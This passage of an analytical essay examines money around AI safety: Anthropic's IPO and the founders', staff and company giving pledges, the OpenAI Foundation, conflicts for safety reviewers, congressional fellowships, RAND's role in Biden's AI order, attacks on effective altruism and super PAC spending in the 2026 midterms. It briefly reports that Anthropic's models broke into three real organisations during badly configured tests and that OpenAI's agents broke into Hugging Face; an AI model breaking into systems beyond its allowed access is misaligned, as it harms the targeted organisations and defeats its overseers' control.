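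Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance profit against a stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes a trust of "financially disinterested" trustees who can choose most of the board. However, Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and thinks the trust looks like a sound governance body rather than an AI safety body. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* identifies the trust's chair as Neil "Buddy" Shah, a leader in global health.

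Other parts of the company's conduct have been less reassuring. Semafor reported that in February 2026 it dropped a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anadolu Agency, a Turkish news service, reported that in July the company disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. The company was founded on worries about safety, but it had the same kind of accident as its rival OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

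Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's core business plan as having AI improve AI research, and believes the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. This is close to the intelligence explosion that the Singularity Institute's supporters feared. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down on its own.

That argument is reasonable, since a company that stops alone loses the lead to less careful rivals. But the more closely a cautious company has to match its rivals' speed, the less its caution can accomplish. In the formula above, *c* moves towards *r*, and the benefit shrinks while the harm from the extra haste remains. The case for Anthropic therefore depends heavily on whether it can get other companies and governments to slow down with it.

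### What the founders' promise is worth

Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The Utah broadcaster KSL carried an Associated Press estimate that this was worth $112 billion at the listing price of $83 a share. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder has between 241 million and 245 million shares. Together they own about 1.7 billion, worth $141 billion at $83, and 80% of that is $113 billion, close to the estimate.

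The pledge's value changes with the share price. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* calculates that investors paid $5.61 a share in March 2025. At that price, the pledge would have been worth less than $8 billion. Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut* gives a high of $111.53 on 19 November 2026 and a low of $79.42 on 24 November, so the pledge's value fell from about $152 billion to $108 billion in five days. That drop was more than 20 times what AI safety's main funders expect to give in all of 2026.

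The founders' pledges are voluntary and they can withdraw them, as Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* points out. But they have one less reason than most founders to keep their shares, because they can give away most of their wealth without giving up control of Anthropic. Their 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters comes from a single special share with no economic value, which a company they jointly own will hold.

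### The company's own fund

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* announced that 5% of the company's shares would go to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, citing TechCrunch estimates, puts the fund's holding at nearly 850 million shares and the next threshold at about $124.50 a share.

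At the listing price, the fund's shares would be worth about $71 billion. An American private foundation of that size would have to distribute about 5% a year, or $3.5 billion. But the fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns, so it doesn't have to give anything away. In Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026), Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, says Anthropic could also take all the money back.

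Anthropic's reason for this structure is flexibility, since it might want to donate to charities or pay particular groups of people directly, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. That is a fair reason to avoid a foundation's rules, but the structure requires the public to trust the company. In Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, Phil Buchanan of the Center for Effective Philanthropy welcomed the commitment but did not want to get too excited before seeing what the fund did.

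The fund may do very little for AI safety. Its main example of a problem to address is the labour market. Anthropic says it keeps its own safety research inside the company because the work also has commercial value. Anthropic has also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, so groups that campaign for AI laws would have trouble getting this money even if Anthropic wanted to support them.

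### How staff give

Anthropic also matches shares that its employees donate. It adds one share for each share given by employees who received job offers on or after 17 May 2024, and three for each share given by longer-serving staff. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), about half of the staff take part.

Protos reports that employees donated shares under this scheme in August 2026, and that Anthropic matched them in October with about 28 million non-voting shares worth $2 billion. The employees must have given between about $700 million and $2 billion, depending on how many donors qualified for the higher matching rate. The total of $2.7 billion to $4 billion is a small part of what the founders, staff and company have promised.

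| Source | Value at $83 a share | Position by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80% pledge | $112 billion | A voluntary promise |
| Public Benefit Fund | $71 billion | Planned shares in a company Anthropic owns |
| Employees' pledges | $20 billion | Depends on staff keeping their promises |
| Matching shares for those pledges | $46 billion | Follows when staff donate |
| August donations and their match | $2.7 billion to $4 billion, at September's valuation | Donated |

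The amounts for employees and matching shares are converted from TechCrunch's estimates, which assumed a price of about $95. TechCrunch's total of up to $156 billion covers the fund, staff pledges and matching, so it must leave out most or all of the founders' $112 billion. The rows may also overlap, since a founder's gift could count towards more than one.

Anthropic says that about 20% of its shares will go to the "public good". The first four rows add up to 17% or 18% of the company, so the 20% seems to include nonbinding promises by the founders.

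Employees cannot yet donate or sell most of their shares because of a lock-up, an agreement that limits insider sales soon after a listing to keep the price from falling. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* says employees could sell 10% on the first day, in November, and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. To sell the rest, they would have to set the number, price and date in advance, in many cases by at least 60 days.

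Anthropic's founders have already sold some of their shares. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, each sold more than $280 million worth, about 1.4% of their individual holdings, to the banks handling the IPO, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. KSL reports that many employees must wait until spring 2027 before they can sell or give away most of their shares.

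A donation may take even longer to reach a charity that will use it. Many employees are likely to use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity set up to hold donations. The donor gets a tax deduction when she puts the shares in and later recommends where the money should go. Anthropic works with Daffy, which provides these accounts. The accounts are convenient for someone who has suddenly become rich and needs time to choose, but the money can sit there for years.

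Donor-advised funds make it hard to see who is paying for what. Observer reports that the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave $126 million in 2024. About $82 million went to a donor-advised fund provider whose public filings do not reveal where the foundation's money ends up. If AI company staff give in the same way, a charity might know that they paid for its research while outsiders do not.

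### How much AI safety might get

Anthropic's founders and staff can give to any cause they like. Daniela Amodei told the Associated Press in May that she expected more support for disease research and for sharing AI's benefits around the world. The Treasury secretary has said that at least one co-founder plans to donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children. Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* describes how animal charities are preparing for donations too.

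Effective altruism will probably influence some of these choices. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one of the movement's conferences in San Francisco early in 2026, more than twice the total from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, so the news site may have a conflict of interest when it writes about AI safety donors. The Financial Times counted more than 60 current and former Anthropic employees who had promised at least 10% of their income through Giving What We Can. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, though, so most people in its matching scheme have made no such public commitment.

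Even a small share of the founders' $112 billion pledge would be a large sum for AI safety. One percent is $1.12 billion, about twice what the main funders gave in 2025 and more than half of the $1.8 billion they expect to give in 2026. Spread over ten years, however, it would add only $112 million a year, or 6% of the 2026 total. To match that total every year for a decade, the founders would have to direct 16% of their pledge to AI safety.

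It is hard to predict from the history of other donors whether people who own or run AI companies will fund AI safety work. Open Philanthropy gave AI safety a growing share of its money. Musk gave the field $10 million in 2015, but in October 2026 he promised every American child a share in SpaceX, his rocket company. Marketplace puts the cost of that promise at roughly $10 billion, a thousand times his 2015 gift. Ray Madoff, a law professor at Boston College, estimated that Musk could save about $7 billion in tax by giving the shares through a charity.

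The prospect of so much money can change what other people do before any of it arrives. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting biological threats, argued in December 2025 that his own donations would do more good now than later if rich new donors were about to fund the charities he cared about. Donors who agree would give sooner, so the pledges could increase small gifts this year and reduce them the next. A charity that took the early donations as the start of steady growth could then run short of money if Anthropic's shares fell.

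Anthropic's seven rich founders and thousands of employees could make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and Alexander Berger of Coefficient does not expect Coefficient to be overwhelmingly dominant among the new donors. But the Anthropic donors are not independent enough to protect the field, because they all depend on the company's share price and many know one another. Many may also give through Coefficient's AI safety fund.

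### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's charitable money for AI safety comes from the OpenAI Foundation. Unlike Anthropic's fund, the foundation is a charity, so its assets have to stay in charitable use. Altman's own fortune comes largely from investments in hundreds of other start-ups, Observer reports, and his most visible charitable project has been a study of unconditional cash payments.

The foundation's giving has grown from a few million dollars in 2024 to a $1 billion drive for AI safety and health in 2026. It is expected to give about $250 million to AI safety that year, which would make it one of the field's three largest funders.

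This is still small compared with the foundation's stake in the company. In September, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which would make each 1% of the company worth $14 billion. The foundation may have trouble turning much of its stake into cash soon, because OpenAI does not plan to list its shares before 2027. Both companies have also left open how they will choose who benefits, Boston 25 News reported in October.

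### Reviewers who need the company's money

AI companies increasingly ask outsiders to check whether their systems are safe. Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 recommends independent reviews and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in the company. But Anthropic's employees may soon fund many of the organisations that could conduct these reviews.

Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, led the work on this policy. He now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. According to Transformer, he wrote that Anthropic's staff "could be a major source of donations" for potential reviewers. A rule against financial interests would stop a reviewer from owning Anthropic shares, but it might not stop a reviewer from getting half its income from Anthropic employees' donations.

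Such a reviewer would have a reason to go easy on Anthropic even if no donor complained. A report that took 1% off the company's share price would reduce the founders' pledge by $1.1 billion, leaving slightly less for every charity hoping for some of that money. This incentive could produce the silence about Anthropic that the Center for AI Safety alleges.

Donors who work in AI may also prefer research that helps their companies. One commenter on the EA Forum predicted that they would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Karnofsky favours work that helps companies reduce risks without slowing them down. Companies are more likely to adopt such work, which is a good reason to favour it, but this preference would leave little money for groups that want to stop the companies.

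Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of not funding her organisation because it serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient may instead doubt that her campaign works, and a rejected applicant is not the best judge of a funder's motives. To its credit, Transformer published the accusation even though Coefficient is its main funder. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit, which kept them from profiting personally, but their philanthropy still has a financial interest in Anthropic because the non-profit gains when the company does well.

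On the other hand, some Anthropic employees are worried about AI and might want to pay for harsh reviews. Donors connected with the industry have funded scrutiny of it before, as Moskovitz did with Redwood Research. In AI ethics, Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and AI investor, gave $10 million in 2017 to help start a fund for research on bias and accountability. A study's funding doesn't by itself make the study wrong, but readers need to know who paid for it.

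Disclosure is the easiest safeguard. When Transformer writes about its donors, it discloses its connections to them. A reviewer could do the same in every report, and also disclose donations from a company's employees. This would be harder with donor-advised funds, because a reviewer may not know who recommended a grant. Disclosure also does not replace any funding a reviewer loses by offending its donors.

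Pooling donations could make reviewers more independent. If employees give to a fund that chooses the reviewers, no single donor can punish a reviewer for a critical report. The fund's managers would still know where the money came from and might worry about next year's donations. Long grants paid in advance would give a reviewer more freedom than annual ones, especially if the funder could not end them early over a critical finding.

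Some organisations try not to depend on the companies at all. FLI refuses money from AI companies, although a donation from an employee's personal account is harder to classify. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. A reviewer could follow this advice by limiting how much of its income comes from any one company's founders and staff combined. A bad report about their company could upset all of them at once, so counting each as a separate donor would understate the risk.

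## Political attacks on donor-funded AI safety groups

People in Washington were asking who paid for AI safety work long before Anthropic's staff had billions to give away. In October 2023 the news site Politico reported that money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna was funding the salaries of AI advisers in Congress. Three years later the Pentagon was posting slogans against effective altruism, and two rival political networks had spent more than $100 million on an election, partly to influence how the government regulates AI.

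### Fellows in Congress

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* was about the Horizon Institute for Public Service. This nonprofit trains technical experts and helps them find one- or two-year posts in government and think tanks, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*. Open Philanthropy effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. By late 2023, Horizon was paying more than a dozen people who worked on AI. The Senate majority leader relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require licences for AI companies, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

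This was legal, because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay people who work temporarily in government. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still called it a conflict of interest. He thought fellows should avoid issues on which their funders want particular policies. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board that oversees congressional ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

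Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the organization had no policy goals, did not choose fellows for their views on long-term AI risk and did not direct them to particular offices. But an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the fellowship would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophes, though it also said applicants did not need any particular worldview.

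The fellows clearly had access, and Open Philanthropy expected them to help draft legislation, but it is harder to show that they changed any. Blumenthal's office said he made his own decisions, though any senator's office would say that. The fellow working for Senator Todd Young mostly dealt with biotechnology.

### RAND and the executive order

RAND, one of America's oldest think tanks, received $15.5 million from Open Philanthropy in the spring of 2023 to study AI and biosecurity. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend the money. In September he joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic.

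That April, the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott had emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several people in another billionaire's policy network. He said he had shown it to about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he made that request because the plan was not final.

In December 2023, Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that RAND had helped write President Biden's executive order on AI by giving the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section requiring companies to report how they trained and tested powerful models. A RAND spokesperson described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), a Politico newsletter, reported that some of RAND's employees feared it had become a vehicle for effective altruism's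 ideas.

RAND's involvement is established, and only its extent is in dispute. Open Philanthropy's money may not have caused it, since Matheny and Alstott had both worked in Biden's White House and officials might well have asked for their advice without any grant. The money probably made it easier for RAND to employ people with time to write drafts. RAND says it does not let funders influence its conclusions, but a funder has no need to influence them if it already agrees with the person running the project.

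### Official inquiries

Nine months later, the reports led to an official inquiry. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny, asking RAND to explain its role in the order, name everyone who had worked on it, and list staff who had also received pay from another organisation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

Senator Ted Cruz pointed out that Biden's executive order on AI contained all six recommendations that RAND's Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate panel about six weeks before Biden signed it. The overlap is good evidence that RAND and the White House agreed, but weaker evidence that RAND persuaded the White House, because officials may have settled on some of the six ideas before Alstott testified.

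Cruz went well beyond the evidence in other parts of the letter. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, although most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. He also presented AI safety standards as a continuation of efforts to censor social media. His letter was a request for information from a member of the minority party, so it did not establish that RAND or Open Philanthropy had done anything wrong.

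Republicans in Congress later used similar arguments about nonprofits against other targets. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee asked OpenAI about deals with companies in which Sam Altman had invested, as part of an investigation into nonprofits' conflicts of interest, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*. In September two Republican committee chairmen accused the Chinese Communist Party of using tax-exempt groups against American data centres, Nomani and Mizell (2026) reported for Fox News in *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*.

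The chairmen were mainly interested in a network linked to Neville Roy Singham, a businessman in Shanghai, rather than in AI safety's donors. But they also asked the tax authorities whether donor-advised funds had hidden the source of the money, according to RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026). A politician could easily ask the same question about AI safety groups once Anthropic's employees start giving through such funds.

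Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists Google's treatment of schools and the export of Nvidia's chips among the investigations they have announced. Companies may therefore soon face more pressure than donors do.

### The campaign against effective altruism

In September 2026 several AI company heads called for slower development, and the Trump administration responded by attacking effective altruism. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and one of its under secretaries called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) also reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, accused groups linked to the movement of forming a "Doomer Industrial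 Complex" that wanted rules likely to handicap America against other countries.

A White House memo called effective altruism globalist and cult-like, according to *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026). The memo also accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families", presumably because some of its donors support animal welfare.

These charges are hard to reconcile with those of 2023, when critics feared that the donors' network would protect the leading AI companies. Sacks thinks it will hold them back. Another charge, which avoids this contradiction, is that the proposed rules would favour Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that it comes from political committees with money from Meta, OpenAI and Trump's allies in technology. Anthropic replies that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. Meta and OpenAI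 compete with Anthropic, so they have an obvious motive for the charge, though this doesn't make it false. Sacks has also started a political committee.

*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an October 2026 investigation by the student newspaper The Stanford Review, makes a more detailed allegation. It claims that effective altruists planned a campaign for a government slowdown of AI and used OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face to promote it. Its evidence is mostly a chain of jobs, grants and donations. For example, Encode AI helped organise the AI employees' letter of July 2026 and has received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute (FLI).

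Many of these links look real, but they don't show a plan. People who have worried about such an accident for years will naturally be ready to act when one happens, and their donors did not make OpenAI's agents attack anybody. *The Stanford Review* also notes that Congressman Ted Lieu, who introduced a bill two days after the companies described the break-in, had received donations from Anthropic, but Lieu had already signed the extinction statement in 2023. The newspaper also gets at least one connection wrong, saying that Jaan Tallinn leads FLI, whose president is Max Tegmark.

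From the left, The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argues that the philosophy is useful to very rich people who want power, because it lets them treat their wealth as a step towards a better future. This objection is to billionaires choosing society's priorities at all, so it would apply even if every grant were public and every grantee honest.

### What the critics get right

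Critics do not need to prove that a donor gave orders, because a funder can support people who already share its concerns and place them where lawmakers have few other experts to ask. In 2023 a senator could have heard Matheny recommend licensing and then read a similar argument by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security. Open Philanthropy had supported both men's think tanks, and one of its grants went specifically to Scharre's work, but their opinions would have looked independent. Lawmakers may give too much weight to agreement between experts who share a funder.

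Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden administration's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, argued that Congress spends so little time on technology that it may act only once. If so, the people who choose which issue Congress takes up have a lot of power, even if they never decide what it does about that issue. Voters can remove a senator who chooses badly, but they can't remove a donor such as Moskovitz.

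The argument about companies' interests is less convincing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a licensing law would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic because only a few companies could afford to comply. Economists call this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes rules to its own advantage. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered that rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest companies and spare small ones.

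A licensing rule would protect large AI companies from start-ups if both needed a licence, but not if the start-ups' models were too weak to need one. If compliance costs $5 million a year, it takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $5 billion and half the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million. OpenAI's Sam Altman urged Congress to require licences, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed them because they looked like "picking winners". Clark's public opposition is some evidence against the claim that Open Philanthropy's grantees were promoting licensing on Anthropic's behalf.

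### Fellowships and published grants

Horizon's defenders are right that paying for congressional fellows is common practice. TechCongress has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). Its founder copied a programme in which the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, sends medical professionals to Congress. It is also normal for fellows to do important work. For example, one TechCongress fellow worked for the Speaker of the House and helped write a report on competition among technology companies.

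Stretton's rule would probably keep many of a health foundation's fellows away from health policy, which would defeat the purpose of sending them. Zwetsloot said he would prefer Congress to employ enough experts of its own. Until it does, the alternative to a donor's fellow may be a company's lobbyist. But the comparison with other fellowships does not fully answer the complaint about Open Philanthropy, which was funding both the fellows and several of the think tanks that advised their offices.

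The second defence is that the grants are public. Cruz's letter supports this, because it cites Open Philanthropy's own web pages for the grants to RAND. However, Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows since the first $3 million, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. A public database is also not much help to a senator who reads a memo without knowing that a donor paid the person who wrote it.

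### Election money on both sides

Supporters of AI safety also argue that the AI industry spends far more than they do. The November 2026 midterm elections are a chance to check this, because two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money to candidates.

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light national regulation, while Public First wants stricter rules. The table combines fundraising figures from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) with spending and results from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

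| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

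Public First spent about a sixth more than Leading the Future, so the claim that industry spends far more does not hold for these two networks. The claim is stronger if Anthropic counts as part of the industry, because its $40 million and Leading the Future's $125 million add up to $165 million, about four times what Public First raised from everyone else. But Anthropic gave its $40 million to support the kind of regulation that safety groups want, so whether to count it on the industry's side depends on whether donations are classified by donor or by the policy they support.

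Rich individuals gave much more. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million, and Brockman and his wife $50 million. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, spent more than $445 million. The total of about $611 million is nearly ten times what Public First spent. This comparison is unfair to the industry, though, because it counts everything these people gave, whatever the reason, and leaves out AI safety donors' personal political gifts. Musk has many interests in Washington besides AI, and without him the total falls to $166 million, or 2.6 times Public First's spending.

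Money can also buy influence outside elections. Companies employ lobbyists all year, and donors pay for policy research. Open Philanthropy's first two large grants to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in 2019 and 2021, came to $97 million, more than either network spent on the midterms. The centre does research rather than campaigning, and says it has complete control over its recommendations. But Politico's sources were worried about this kind of spending, and pointing to industry's election budget does little to address their concern.

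Neither side was completely open about its money. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future has a nonprofit arm that can run issue ads without naming its donors. It also argues that the groups that want stricter rules have a transparency problem.

### What the money bought

Leading the Future's better record in November mostly reflects the candidates it chose, many of whom were in safe seats. It lost most of its riskier bets. In South Carolina, Republican senator Darline Graham lost even though two committees, one from Leading the Future's network and one closely linked to it, spent $4.8 million backing her. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First had similar trouble with Republicans and did better with Democrats. Since Democrats were winning almost everywhere,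 these results are very weak evidence about the effect of AI money.

Public First can still point to two valuable wins. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote major state AI laws, are going to Congress. Rutinel made his support for such laws central to his campaign, so opposing the industry evidently did not keep him from winning.

The two networks spent heavily in the primaries, where voters often know little about the candidates. The Intercept found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The clearest contest between them was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, while Public First spent $15 million to support him. Bores lost and blamed AI "oligarchs", but Public First had spent almost twice as much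 as Leading the Future, so he probably did not lose for lack of money. Negative advertisements may work better than positive ones, or Manhattan's Democrats may have preferred another candidate for reasons unrelated to AI.

In September, Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future's network another $25 million, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which cites The New York Times.

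### Whether the attacks worked

The administration's attacks did not noticeably calm the public. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and says that feeling against AI seems to have grown since the attacks began. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The break-ins by AI agents and the arguments over data centres explain this better than any backlash in favour of effective altruism. Many people probably still have no opinion of the movement.

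The movement's leaders claim to have benefited from the attacks. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said "people are curious to learn about us now" and pointed to attendance at its October conference in New York, according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). He has an interest in saying so, and conference attendance doesn't measure how many people the attacks put off.

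The earlier reports did not stop the grants or the hiring either. Open Philanthropy's commitments to AI safety doubled between 2024 and 2025, after Politico's articles and Cruz's letter. In November 2025, two years after the first report, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* made much the same complaint about Horizon. The fellows may have kept their access partly because some Republicans wanted the same policies. For example, people worried about China's military often agree with effective altruists that America should limit exports of advanced chips.

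Some of Trump's supporters were also willing to ignore the attacks. In May 2026 more than 60 of them, including Steve Bannon, signed a letter from the campaign group Humans First asking Trump to have the government examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, an article on the group's origins, quotes a claim that effective altruists had hired half a dozen Republican lobbyists and firms as "cover". That may be true, but nearly any group would hire Republicans when they control the White House and Congress.

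The attacks may have influenced officials more than voters, although the administration had its own reasons to oppose regulation. It feared falling behind China and frightening investors, and would probably have resisted a slowdown no matter who funded the people asking for one. Even so, two weeks after the Pentagon's post, Trump signed the voluntary White House accord with Anthropic and five other companies.

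Any damage is more likely among people who need to work with both parties. A Republican staffer who agrees with a safety group may now hesitate to be seen with it, and a think tank may turn down a grant to avoid a letter like the one Cruz sent to RAND. Neither decision would appear in a poll or a grants database. Some people have also distanced themselves from the movement. AFP describes Dario Amodei as a key early figure who now keeps away from it.
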